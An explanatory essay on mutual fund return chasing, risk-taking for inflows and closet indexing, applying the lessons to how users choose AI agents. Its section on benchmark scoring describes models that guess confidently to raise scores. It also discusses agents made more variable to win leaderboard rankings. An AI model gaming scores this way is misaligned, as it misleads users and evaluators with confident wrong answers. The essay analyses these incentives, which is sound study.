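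$$A_T = A_0(1+r)^T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t\,(1+r)^{T-t}$$

Here $r$ is a monthly rate, which Ptak converts into a yearly one. Months in which clients had more money invested count for more.

The trouble is that return chasing produces a gap even when it does no harm. Suppose a fund returns either 20% or 0% each year, on the toss of a coin. A client starts with $100 in it, doubles the holding after a 20% year and halves it after a 0% year. The rest of the client's money is in another fund of the same kind. There are four equally likely outcomes:

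| Year 1 | Year 2 | Fund's yearly return | Client's dollar-weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 0% | 20% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The client never beats the fund and trails it by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year. But moving between funds has cost the client nothing on average, because every fund has the same expected return of 10% next year. Riley (2026), in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?*, likewise argues that if returns were random, chasing them would create a large gap between the funds' returns and the clients' returns but leave clients' expected wealth unchanged.

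Hayley (2018), in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects*, calls this the hindsight effect and works out its size. A dollar-weighted return is approximately an average of the returns in each period, weighted by how much money was invested. When clients add money after a good year, all later years gain weight, so the good year itself loses weight. When they withdraw after a bad year, the bad year gains weight. Both changes pull the average down, and both happen after the returns in question, too late to affect what anyone earned. If new money as a share of assets equals $w$ times the amount by which the last return exceeded its mean, and returns are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then over a long period

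$$\text{gap} \approx -\frac{w\sigma^2}{2}$$

For example, suppose every extra 10 points of return attracts new money worth 5% of assets, so $w$ is 0.5, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 18%. The gap is then about 0.8 points a year, even without bad timing.

Real bad timing means putting money in before poor returns. To measure it, researchers have to separate how flows relate to later returns from how they relate to earlier ones. Muñoz and Vicente did this for American share funds from 1990 to 2016. According to Hayley, they split a gap of 1.80 points a year into 1.09 points of hindsight and 0.71 points of bad timing. Hayley objects that they used each fund's own average over the period as its expected return. If a fund's early returns are above that average, its later returns must be below it, so money that arrives after a good start automatically looks badly timed. Hayley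 calculates that, because of this error, a third of the gap would look like bad timing even if there were none. A third of 1.80 is 0.60, and subtracting that from 0.71 leaves about 0.1 points of bad timing.

Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, found that poor timing cost clients 0.10% a year from 2015 to 2024, a similar figure for a more recent period. They used the sample from Morningstar's 2025 edition, which also reported a gap of 1.2 points. An earlier draft, summarised in CXO Advisory's *Don't Mind the Gap?*, covered 2013 to 2022 and put the cost of timing at 0.03% a year. In that draft, changing Morningstar's method reduced the gap itself from 1.7 points to 0.08. Most of the reduction therefore seems to have come from recalculating the gap, and only a little from separating timing from hindsight.

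Morningstar's figure is still a fair description of what the average dollar earned, and it gives savers a reason not to plan on a fund's advertised return. But it doesn't show that chasing cost clients 1.2% a year. Ptak warns against reading the gap as proof of "dumb money" and notes that saving part of every pay cheque can open one too. The breakdown by type of fund also fits poorly with return chasing. American stock funds had the best returns of any group, at 13.3% a year, and a gap of only 0.4 points. Yet over the decade clients took a net $1.55 trillion out of them and put $1.45 trillion into taxable bond funds, which returned 3.0%. Moving from the best performers to some of the worst is the opposite of return chasing, and it lowers the return on the average dollar. Some of this shift was probably older savers reducing their risk, and some may have been money moving to newer stock funds,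 which the study leaves out.

The 0.10% figure covers all clients together, so some may have lost a great deal while others gained. Ptak's clearest case of bad timing is the group of bitcoin funds that opened in January 2024. Clients put in the most money after the price had risen a long way, and withdrew money when it fell. By June 2026 the funds had returned 8.5% a year, but the average dollar in them had lost 5.8% a year. One rise and fall of one asset can't show that money arriving after a rise does worse in general. Riley also found no significant gain from timing. For the market as a whole, the evidence is that clients who chase returns do about as well as clients who don't, before tax and trading costs.

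### Why chasing can be rational

If managers differ in skill, past returns carry some information about it, so moving money towards good results makes sense. Yet the clients who do so don't end up ahead. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green offered an explanation in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). In their model, everyone is rational and money follows past returns, but past returns still don't predict future ones.

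Nobody in the model knows a manager's skill for certain. Clients form an estimate from the track record and revise it after each year's return. They then put money into any fund that they expect to beat an index fund after fees. What stops them is that a fund earns less on each dollar as it grows. A manager with $10 million can buy a promising share without anyone noticing, but an order a thousand times larger pushes the price up before it is complete, and the manager also runs out of best ideas and has to use weaker ones. In a simplified version of the model, clients expect to beat the index by

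$$\varphi - f - aq$$

where $\varphi$ is their estimate of what the manager could add on a small sum, $f$ is the fee, $q$ is the size of the fund and $a$ is the loss in return for each unit of size. Money comes in until this is zero, which happens at $q = (\varphi - f)/a$.

Suppose clients think a manager could add 3 points a year to the index's return, the fee is 1 point, and each billion dollars in the fund lowers the return by half a point. The fund settles at $4 billion, where clients can expect only to match the index. After a very good year, they raise their estimate to 3.5 points, and new money takes the fund to $5 billion, where they can again expect only to match the index. The company's yearly fees have risen from $40 million to $50 million. The manager's skill determines how large the fund gets, and the company collects the value of that skill in fees, while clients earn an ordinary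 return.

So the weak persistence that Ganti and colleagues found could mean either that managers lack skill or that money reached the skilled ones quickly and used up their advantage. The model also fits the recovery of managers whom pension sponsors had fired, since a manager with less money to invest should earn more on each dollar. But a return to average luck would produce the same recovery.

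Clients are probably less rational than Berk and Green's model assumes. Ling and colleagues cite a survey by Choi and Robertson (2020) in which individual investors inferred skill from past returns but did not understand that a fund's size hurts its performance. Such clients would keep adding money after the fund had reached the right size. If they pushed the fund in the example to $7 billion, it would trail the index by a percentage point. Ling and colleagues also found that index funds attract more money when their price charts have an appealing shape, even though these funds involve no stock-picking skill to learn about. This is better evidence of naive chasing than their finding that funds with attractive charts did no better later, because Berk and Green's model predicts that result with rational clients too.

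### Agents can grow without getting worse

AI agents mostly lack this limit. If a coding agent gains a thousand new clients, its provider runs more copies of the same software, and each copy can work as well as the first. In the formula, $a$ is close to zero, so a better agent keeps its advantage however much work it takes on. A small difference in estimated competence could send nearly all the work to one agent.

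Chasing recent results can benefit people who use AI agents in a way it doesn't benefit fund investors, provided the results reflect competence. When a fund investor finds a skilled manager, other investors usually do too, and their money reduces the benefit. A user who finds a better agent can keep the benefit however many others find it.

A higher price could cancel out the benefit of choosing the best agent, as growth in size does for funds. The provider of the best agent can raise its price until users gain no more from it than from the runner-up. Users would then be paying for the agent's reputation, including any part of it that came from luck. Size can matter for agents too, because a provider short of computing power may slow its agent down or have it do less checking on each job. In competitive tasks, such as trading shares or bidding in the same auctions, an agent's methods stop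 giving any user an edge once thousands of people use it, so Berk and Green's argument applies again.

When agents are easy to copy and don't compete against each other on tasks, one that gets lucky early can keep its lead. Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 80% of tasks in the long run, but in their first ten tasks A succeeds nine times and B seven. Every user then picks A. After another thousand tasks, A's success rate has dropped to about 80%, but B's is still 70% because nobody has given B any work. A mutual fund can recover from a bad start because it publishes a return every year, even if most of its clients have left, but an agent whose record depends on client work can't improve that record once users stop choosing it.

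Shrinkage helps here. If A and B belong to the group of 110 agents in the earlier example, B's 70% on ten tasks becomes an estimate of 80.3%, and A's 80.1% on 1,010 tasks becomes 80.2%. A user who made this correction would see no reason to avoid B. Public tests also help, because Arena assigns tasks at random, so agents that users have stopped choosing still get work.

### How people react to a single result

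Most users don't do these calculations, and a single result can sway them more than it should. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a set of five experiments with students. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. Students judged the doctor's thinking more favourably when told the man had survived than when told he had died, although the decision and the odds were the same. Good outcomes also led other students to give higher ratings when asked how competent the decision maker was, or how willing they would be to let that person decide for them. Students who were asked whether outcomes should count said they should not.

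The students already had all the information the doctor had, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. But users of an AI agent often can't see how it reached its result, and then the result is evidence of the agent's competence. Users show the bias when they give one result more weight than it deserves, or when they still rely on it even though they could read the agent's reasoning and the odds.

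People may be harsher still when software makes the mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. It isn't clear how far this applies to a choice between two AI agents, since both are software, but users might leave an agent they have seen fail for one they haven't seen in use.

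Suppose a user with this habit picks one of the 110 agents at random, keeps it until its first failure and then picks another at random. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks lasts ten tasks on average, and one that succeeds on 80% lasts five, so the better agents do one in six of the tasks although they are only one in eleven of the agents. The user's success rate is 81.7%, compared with an average of 80.9% for staying with the first agent. To gain less than one percentage point, the user has to change agents every five or six tasks on average. If setting up a new agent costs more than about 4% of what a successful task is worth, the user would do better to stay with the first one. The user would also drop 65% of the better agents they tried within ten tasks of picking them.

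When no results exist yet, people have to guess which agent will suit them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, gave 267 Americans that choice. Each person first picked one from each of 13 pairs of lotteries, some safer and some riskier, and then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Ellis and Huang built two agents for each person on Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent the person's 13 choices and the other only the written instructions. Each person decided which agent should act for them, with real money at stake. They then made their own choices in 13 new pairs, which served as the test.

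The agent built from a person's past choices matched 74% of their new decisions, the agent built from their instructions matched 71%, and an agent with no information about the person matched 65%. Leaving out ties, 56% of people picked whichever of their own two agents matched them more often, which is not significantly better than a coin toss. Most people (82%) picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were wrong. Those who trusted their written instructions thought the agent built from them was ahead when on average it was behind, and those who trusted their past choices greatly overestimated the lead of the agent built from those choices.

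This was a hard test of judgement because the average difference between the two agents was less than half a question out of 13. Luck must often have decided which one came out ahead, so even someone who knew which agent was better in the long run would have picked the loser fairly often. The experiment also did not test return chasing, because people chose before either agent had a record. It does suggest that a user's confidence in an agent is a poor guide when there are no results to go by. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, the match rose to 73%. Showing the agent a person's choices on just two of the harder lottery pairs worked about as well as the instructions people wrote themselves.

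## When does choice by results reward risk-taking?

Clients who chase returns respond more strongly to some results than to others. A fund that climbs from poor to average may attract almost no new money, while one that climbs from good to excellent attracts a lot. Economists use the term "flow-performance relationship" to describe how the money flowing into a fund depends on its returns. The shape of this relationship determines whether a fund, or an AI agent, gains by taking risks.

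Suppose two agents have scores that follow a bell curve. Agent A is more competent, averaging 10 with a standard deviation of 1, while agent B is more variable, averaging 9 with a standard deviation of 3. If only scores above 13 win new users, B gets nearly all of them, because it scores that high 9% of the time and A only 0.1%. If users instead ignore high scores but leave after a score below 8, A is the safer agent, because it stays above 8 on 98% of jobs, compared with 63% for B.

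An agent with average score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ clears a bar $c$ with probability

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A and B are equally likely to clear a bar of 10.5, with a chance of 31% each. B is more likely to clear any higher bar, and A any lower one.

### Why variability can pay

A convex reward rises faster for very good results than it falls for bad ones. If $f(X)$ is the reward for a result $X$ and $f$ is convex, a rule known as Jensen's inequality applies:

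$$E[f(X)] \ge f(E[X])$$

When the curve bends upwards, variable results bring at least as much reward on average as getting the average result every time. For a smooth curve and modest variation, the difference is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2$, where $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends upwards. On a straight line the difference is zero, so variability has no effect. If the curve bends downwards, the difference is negative and steady results bring more reward.

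Ryan (2022), in *Are fund managers rewarded for taking cyclical risks?*, applies this to fund managers. Suppose a fund has $1 billion. Investors add money worth 3% of its assets for each percentage point by which it beats its index, and withdraw 0.5% for each point by which it trails. If the manager matches the index, the fund attracts no new money. If the manager instead makes a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 10 points against the index, the fund either takes in 30% or loses 5%. On average the bet attracts $125 million, although clients gain nothing from it on average.

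The manager may even gain from a bet that is bad for clients. If the bet either wins 8 points or loses 12, clients lose $20 million on average, but the fund attracts an average of $90 million in new money.

With the bar of 13 in the first example, the reward isn't convex over the whole range of scores, because a score of 20 earns no more than a score of 14. But an agent that normally falls short of the bar is in much the same position as the manager, since it loses nothing by scoring worse and wins users if it scores much better.

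### How fund clients treat the best and the worst

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, studied 690 American stock funds from 1971 to 1990. Each year they ranked the funds against others of the same type and estimated how strongly new money rose with rank in each fifth of the ranking. Within the top fifth, moving up five percentiles was associated with extra inflows of 8.4% of the fund's assets. The same move anywhere else was associated with extra inflows of 0% to 1.4%, and in the bottom fifth rank made practically no difference. The pattern was similar when they ranked funds on three or five years of returns.

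On these estimates, a fund at the 80th percentile had a lot to gain from a gamble. If it rose to the top, it could expect extra inflows of about 34% of its assets, and if it fell to the 60th percentile, it would lose only about 1%. A fund in the middle that could move only ten percentiles either way had almost nothing to gain.

Most of these data leave out funds that closed, so they could undercount clients who left after bad results. For 1987 to 1990, Sirri and Tufano also had data on the closed funds. They counted each closure as the loss of all the fund's money and still found that clients responded strongly to results among the top funds and much more weakly among the bottom funds.

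Sirri and Tufano explain this pattern by the effort it takes to search for funds. Most households can't study hundreds of funds, so they notice the ones that appear in magazines and advertisements. Investors responded most strongly to good performance among funds with high fees, which Sirri and Tufano treat as a sign of heavy marketing. Users who look only at the first few names on a leaderboard of AI agents may behave similarly, but this is an inference from funds.

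Sirri and Tufano compare the fund company's position to holding a call option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price. The holder profits if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. They add that the fund's option may not be entirely free, because among funds with similar ranks and fees, the more volatile ones attracted slightly less money, although the evidence for this was weak.

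### Do managers take the bet?

Because investors compare funds by calendar year, a manager who is behind in June has six months to catch up. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, treated the year as a tournament and followed 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to raise their volatility more over the rest of the year than funds that were ahead.

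A fund's returns can also become more volatile because the market does, even if the manager changes nothing. In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, Chevalier and Ellison (1995) therefore looked at what the funds owned. They estimated the flow curve for 1982 to 1992 and used it to work out whether a fund with a given return so far would gain from more risk or from less. They then compared the shares funds held in September and in December. Funds had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in the direction the curve predicted.

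The cost to clients comes from Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, who studied 2,335 American share funds between 1980 and 2006. For each fund, they calculated how volatile its current holdings would have been over the previous three years and subtracted the volatility of the fund's actual returns over the same three years:

$$RS = \sigma_{\text{holdings}} - \sigma_{\text{realised}}$$

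Both figures cover the same months, so a turbulent market raises both and its effect largely cancels out. A positive $RS$ means the manager has moved into a riskier portfolio.

In a typical quarter, about 13% of funds had raised their yearly volatility by more than 2.5 points. These funds then earned an alpha of −2.6% a year, compared with −0.7% for funds whose risk had hardly changed. For a client with $10,000 invested, that difference amounts to $190 a year.

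Over the next year, 15.2% of the riskier funds ranked in the top tenth of all funds, compared with 8.7% of the stable ones, and the riskier funds were three times as likely to reach the top 1%. But 17.7% of them ranked in the lowest tenth, compared with 7.1% of the stable funds. Like agent B, the riskier funds had a lower average and a better chance of an outstanding result.

Managers might raise risk because they see good opportunities. The poor returns are evidence against that, but they could come either from managers gambling for new clients or from managers who are bad at the job. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at which funds had the most to gain from new clients. A fund with high fees earns more from each new dollar, and earlier studies had found that flows respond more strongly to performance at young and small funds.

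All three kinds of fund raised risk more often and did particularly badly after doing so. Among funds with above-average fees, for example, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points and then had an alpha of −2.9% a year. For funds with lower fees, the figures were 10.5% and −1.2%. Yet high-fee funds as a whole did only slightly worse than low-fee funds, by less than the difference in fees, so their managers don't seem to have been less able. Gambling for new money is therefore a more likely explanation than lower ability, though the evidence about what managers intended is indirect.

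Most of the damage came from portfolios concentrated in a few companies or industries. Funds that raised risk by holding less cash, or by buying shares that swing more with the market, lost little as a result.

### Is the reward really convex?

In *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, Spiegel and Zhang (2013) seriously challenge the fund evidence. They argue that clients respond linearly to returns and that the convex curve comes from pooling dissimilar funds.

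An invented example shows how this can happen. Old funds attract no new money in an average year. Each percentage point of return above the average brings in new money equal to 0.5% of their assets, and each point below it loses them the same amount. Young funds are growing, so they attract 20% in an average year, and each point adds or subtracts 2%. Within each group, new money rises in a straight line with returns. Young funds' returns vary more, so they make up half of the funds with the highest returns and half of those with the lowest, but only a tenth of those in the middle.

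| Return compared with the average fund | Flow to old funds | Flow to young funds | Share of young funds | Average flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points below | −5% | 0% | 50% | −2.5% |
| Equal | 0% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 points above | 5% | 40% | 50% | 22.5% |

No fund in the table would gain by gambling. A young fund that takes a bet of 10 points either way gets an inflow of 0% or 40%, which averages to the 20% it would have had without the bet. But a researcher who sees only the last column might conclude that gambling is strongly rewarded, because a good year adds 20.5 points to the average fund's flow and a bad year takes away only 4.5.

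Spiegel and Zhang confirm that flows look convex when measured as a percentage of each fund's assets, but most of the convexity disappears once they allow for differences between funds. They also measure flows by the change in a fund's share of the market, which is less sensitive to such differences, and find no convexity.

Other studies differ on how general the pattern is. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance* (Ma, 2013) surveys the research and describes many conflicting results. Ryan studied funds in the euro area from 2004 to 2019 and found that investors responded more strongly to good results than to bad ones in share funds and in all three kinds of bond fund examined. For share funds, the difference was greater when prices were rising. That fits poorly with *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010), which reports that flows to top funds fall when funds in general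 are doing well.

Broman and Lovelace found in *A U‐Shaped Flow–Performance Sensitivity Across the Globe* that yearly flows respond strongly to very good and very bad results but only weakly to those in between, especially in the latest decade. A fund near the bottom would then risk losing a lot of money by gambling, although a fund near the top could still gain. Over three-year periods they found the usual convex shape, and they rule out differences between funds as the cause of their results.

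They attribute the strong response to bad results mainly to clients' fear of being last to leave. When many clients cash out, the fund has to sell holdings quickly, and those who stay bear part of the cost. People who use AI agents don't share a pool of investments like this, so they have less reason to leave quickly when others do.

Managers' behaviour has also changed. *Compensation incentives and risk taking behavior*, a study of funds from 1976 to 1993, found that losing managers took extra risk in the early years but not in the later ones. In the later years, winning managers reduced their risk towards the end of the year. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that flows became less responsive to high returns after 2000, which made the curve less convex. Before 2000, low performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but they stopped doing so afterwards.

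Managers' risk-taking faded along with the convex curve, which suggests that the curve was not just a statistical artefact, although managers may have been responding to a reward that they wrongly believed in. The fund record therefore supports only the limited conclusion that clients sometimes reward variability, most plausibly near the top of the ranking. Huang and colleagues' estimate of how much worse funds did after raising their risk does not depend on whether the added risk attracted money.

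### A contest in which only rank counts

When a contest announces its prizes, the reward curve is known and doesn't have to be estimated. In the M6 contest's year-long investment challenge, teams of up to five people chose new portfolios every four weeks from 100 assets, half of them American shares and half exchange-traded funds. The organisers ranked the teams by return divided by volatility and rewarded the top five overall and the top three in each quarter. *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) analysed the 163 teams that took part for the whole year.

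Staněk tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected score and found that the differences between their scores were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.926). A year is too short for skill to show reliably. In Staněk's simulations, a team that could predict prices well enough to nearly double the score of a simple portfolio of all 100 assets still finished outside the top ten 85% of the time.

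Two strategies in the simulations also closely resemble agents A and B. The simple portfolio, which held every asset in equal amounts, had an expected score of 6.4 and came first in 0.1% of contests. A random mixture of bets on rising and falling prices had an expected score of 3.0 but came first in 0.6%. Dividing by volatility removed the reward for plain risk-taking, but a team could still improve its chance of winning by being different from the others.

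Most teams bet mainly on rising prices, and these bets made up about 75% of their positions. A team that did the same would do well when its rivals did well, so it could hardly overtake them. Staněk worked out the best strategy for a team that cares only about first place. The team starts with mostly bets on falling prices. If it gets ahead, it switches to positions like its rivals', so that they can't easily catch up. If it is far behind, or time is short, it takes positions opposite to theirs again.

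In the simulations this strategy won 1.9% of contests, three times as often as a random portfolio would, although its expected score was −6.8. When Staněk reshuffled the prices and portfolios from the real contest, the strategy won 5.9% of the time, partly because market returns were poor that year and bets on falling prices did better than usual. In both settings it was also unusually likely to finish at the very bottom.

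The actual portfolios fit this pattern. Teams with a below-median share of bets on rising prices took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year. They were also overrepresented at the bottom. An unusual portfolio tends to land at one end of the ranking whatever its owner intended, so these results don't show that the winners chose theirs strategically. The entrants were teams of people, so the contest is evidence about the effect of ranking by results and not about how AI agents behave.

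### New agents have less to lose

An agent without users can't lose any. This gives a newcomer more reason than an established agent to prefer variable results.

Suppose a score above 13 brings 1,000 new users, and existing users leave after a score below 8. A developer can release either agent A or agent B. A newcomer with no users can expect about 1 user from releasing A and 91 from releasing B. A developer with 1,000 users can expect to have 979 after releasing A and 722 after releasing B. In the same market, then, the newcomer does better with B, the less competent agent.

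A developer could make a coding agent's results more variable by having it attempt a complete redesign when a small repair would do. Some users would get an impressive program, and others would get one that no longer runs.

The fund evidence also suggests this, since Huang and colleagues found that young and small funds raised their risk more often. The incentive could be stronger for AI agents, because the agent with the best past results could serve nearly the whole market without performing worse. Both points are inferences about AI agents, since the fund studies concern human managers and the calculation for A and B shows what would be rewarded but doesn't show what developers or agents actually do.

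This can happen without any developer intending it. Suppose a leaderboard lists 50 agents like A and 50 more variable agents like B, and each has done one job. An agent like B will rank first more than 99% of the time, even though A would beat B in 62% of direct comparisons, because with so many entrants the winning score is far above what A usually achieves. If users choose the leader and other developers copy it, the variable type spreads although its work is worse on average.

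A longer record reduces this advantage. If each of the 100 agents has done 25 jobs and the leaderboard ranks them by average score, one of the variable agents leads about a third of the time. After 100 jobs each, a variable agent almost never leads, unless the jobs are so alike that one risky approach happens to suit them all.

Users who react strongly to failure reward reliability instead of risk-taking. Someone who drops an accounting agent after its first serious mistake gives more work to an agent that rarely makes one, and doesn't need occasional brilliance. The same agent could face both kinds of user at different stages if it gets noticed for an outstanding result but stays in use by avoiding bad ones.

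### Guessing when errors cost nothing

Many tests of AI models similarly limit the penalty for a bad result. They give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models continue to state falsehoods with confidence.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$ if it answers and 0 if it says it doesn't know. Answering is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that declining to answer is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

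Consider two models that take a test of 100 questions. Both know 70 of the answers. On the other 30, one model says that it doesn't know, while the other guesses and is right a fifth of the time. The guessing model scores 76 and the careful one 70, so the guessing model ranks higher even though it gave 24 wrong answers and the careful one gave none. Unlike agent B, the guessing model doesn't lower its average score by taking risks. The ranking doesn't include the harm that wrong answers cause users.

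Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which uses real software problems and marks each proposed repair as a pass or a fail. An agent that can't find the fault gets zero whether it says so or submits a repair that doesn't work, so submitting a guess can only help its score. But a developer who receives a bad repair has to spend time reviewing it and may not notice what is wrong.

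The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\lambda$$

This is above zero only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than $t$ confident should therefore set the penalty at

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guessing model's score drops from 76 to 52, while the careful model still scores 70.

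The penalty can reflect the harm an error does to the user. If a working repair saves a developer one hour and a faulty one wastes three, the agent should submit a repair only when it is more than 75% confident that it works. This harm varies between users, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test's instructions. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy could then do well at every threshold. If the tester keeps the penalty secret, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and a model that suits a test with a small penalty will do badly on a test with a large one.

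Kalai and colleagues prove a result about the best response to a scoring rule, but they report no experiment in which changing the rule changed a model's behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports one, in which models trained on questions with checkable answers and received a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

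*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model only one level of caution. TruthRL, an earlier method, uses a penalty of 1, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50% for every question. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's method instead trains one model to follow whatever threshold it is given, and the paper reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

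There is direct evidence that the scoring rule used in training affects how often models guess, but it comes from models answering questions. Extending it to agents competing for users is an inference. Users also penalize wrong answers by how they react. If they switch to another agent as readily after "I don't know" as after a wrong answer, wrong answers carry no extra penalty, and an agent that guesses will keep more users. If they forgive an honest refusal but leave after an error, guessing helps the agent only when it is confident enough.

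## When does choice by results reward doing what others do?

A fund manager benefits from gambling when a good result wins more clients than a bad one loses. If clients leave quickly after a bad result, the manager may do better by never standing out. The simplest way to do this is to hold nearly the same shares as the benchmark index, so that the fund can't fall far behind it. Economists call this closet indexing when the fund still charges the fees of an actively managed one.

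### Measuring how far a fund differs from its index

Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto introduced the usual measure, active share, in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* (2009). It is the share of a fund's portfolio that differs from its benchmark index:

$$\text{Active share} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|w_{\text{fund},i} - w_{\text{index},i}\right|$$

Here $w_{\text{fund},i}$ is the share of the fund's money in stock $i$, and $w_{\text{index},i}$ is the weight of the same stock in the index. For an invented index of three stocks:

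| Stock | Index | Fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| C | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The differences add up to 30 points, so the active share is 15%. The formula halves the sum because every point the manager adds to one stock comes out of another. The other 85% of the portfolio matches the index, and a client could buy it cheaply from an index fund.

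Only the part of a fund that differs from the index can beat it, but the client pays the fee on the whole fund. *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance* (Petajisto, 2013) gives the example of a fund with yearly costs of 1.5% and an active share of 33%, whose client pays the equivalent of 4.5% a year on the active part. At the same 1.5%, a client of the fund in the table would pay the equivalent of 10% a year on the active part.

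About half of an index, by value, beats the index as a whole. A manager who bought only stocks they expected to beat the index would therefore never need an active share below 50%. A fund below that level holds some stocks only to stay close to the index. Petajisto usually sets the cut-off for closet indexing at 60%.

Active share can understate a bet on a whole industry, so researchers often combine it with tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the index's. Suppose an index covers 50 industries with 20 companies each. A manager who picks one company from every industry has an active share of about 95% but a low tracking error, because the bets are spread out. A manager who puts a little extra into every technology company has a much lower active share but may have a higher tracking error, because technology stocks rise and fall together. Closet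 indexers have both low active share and low tracking error.

### How common closet indexing is and what it costs

By the end of 2009, closet indexers held about a third of the money in American share funds, according to Petajisto, compared with a fifth in openly passive index funds. Petajisto also sorted the active funds by both measures and followed their returns from 1990 to 2009. In this comparison, the closet indexers are roughly the fifth of funds with the lowest active share:

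| Type of fund | Average active share | Yearly costs | Return against the index, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock pickers | 97% | 1.41% | +1.26 points |
| Moderately active | 83% | 1.25% | −0.52 points |
| Closet indexers | 59% | 1.05% | −0.91 points |

The closet indexers roughly matched their indexes before costs, so they trailed by nearly the full amount of their costs.

Fidelity Magellan, once the largest American mutual fund, had an active share of over 90% in the early years under Peter Lynch, whose record made it famous. After Robert Stansky took over in 1996, its active share fell to 40% within two years and later settled at 33% to 35%. Over roughly ten years, the fund trailed the S&P 500 by about 1% a year. Stansky denied that the fund was a closet indexer. The fund's size doesn't explain the drop in active share, because the previous manager had raised it from 62% to 76%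 while assets grew from $20 billion to $55 billion.

*The Mutual Fund Industry Worldwide* (Cremers, Ferreira and colleagues, 2013) applied the 60% cut-off to funds in 32 countries. In 2010, closet indexers managed 15% of share-fund assets in the United States and about 30% elsewhere. The American figure is half of Petajisto's for the year before. One likely reason is that the count depends on which index each fund is compared with. For most funds, Petajisto used the index named in the fund's own prospectus, while Cremers and colleagues used one assigned by a data company.

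Closet indexers cost their clients almost as much as truly active funds did, 1.64% a year compared with 1.66%. An American index fund cost 0.26%. Cremers and colleagues also found that active funds differed more from their indexes in countries where index funds were cheap, although the effect was small.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) also looked for closet indexers, examining 2,600 funds for 2012 to 2014. According to Dew, in *EU regulator clamps down on 'closet' trackers*, 15% of the share funds had an active share below 60% and a tracking error below 4%. International Adviser reported that about 7% fell below stricter limits of 50% and 3%. ESMA (2016) called the analysis "only a first indication". The fund industry's European association objected that some funds that score low on both measures are still actively managed, according to William Fry's *EFAMA Issues Report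 on Closet Index Funds* (2016). Mondaq reported that Luxembourg's regulator then looked more closely at how the funds were managed and found no closet indexers, apart from one case still under examination.

ESMA researchers Danieli, Harris and Pichini later studied 3,206 European funds from 2010 to 2018 in *Closet indexing indicators and investor outcomes* (2020), and flagged those whose returns followed their index very closely. The share of flagged funds ranged from about 5% in 2017 to 11% in 2018, according to their summary, *Costs and performance of potential closet index funds* (2020). After costs, the flagged funds' alpha, a measure of risk-adjusted return, was between 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points lower than that of the other funds. Their costs were only about 0.06 percentage points lower, or €6 a year on €10,000.

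It is less clear that clients gain by seeking out funds with a high active share. Andrea Frazzini, Jacques Friedman and Lukasz Pomorski disputed that claim in *Deactivating Active Share* (2016). As Danieli and colleagues report, they found that American funds with a high active share did better, but the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for the funds' different benchmarks. Danieli and colleagues' own result for active share also loses significance in some checks, such as when they use the index named in each fund's prospectus and control for other differences between funds.

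The case against closet indexing doesn't depend on settling this dispute. William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that active funds as a group hold roughly the whole market. On average, they should therefore match the market's return before costs and trail it after costs. A closet indexer's client can expect to trail the index by about as much as the average active client, but has almost no chance of beating it, which is what the fee is supposed to buy.

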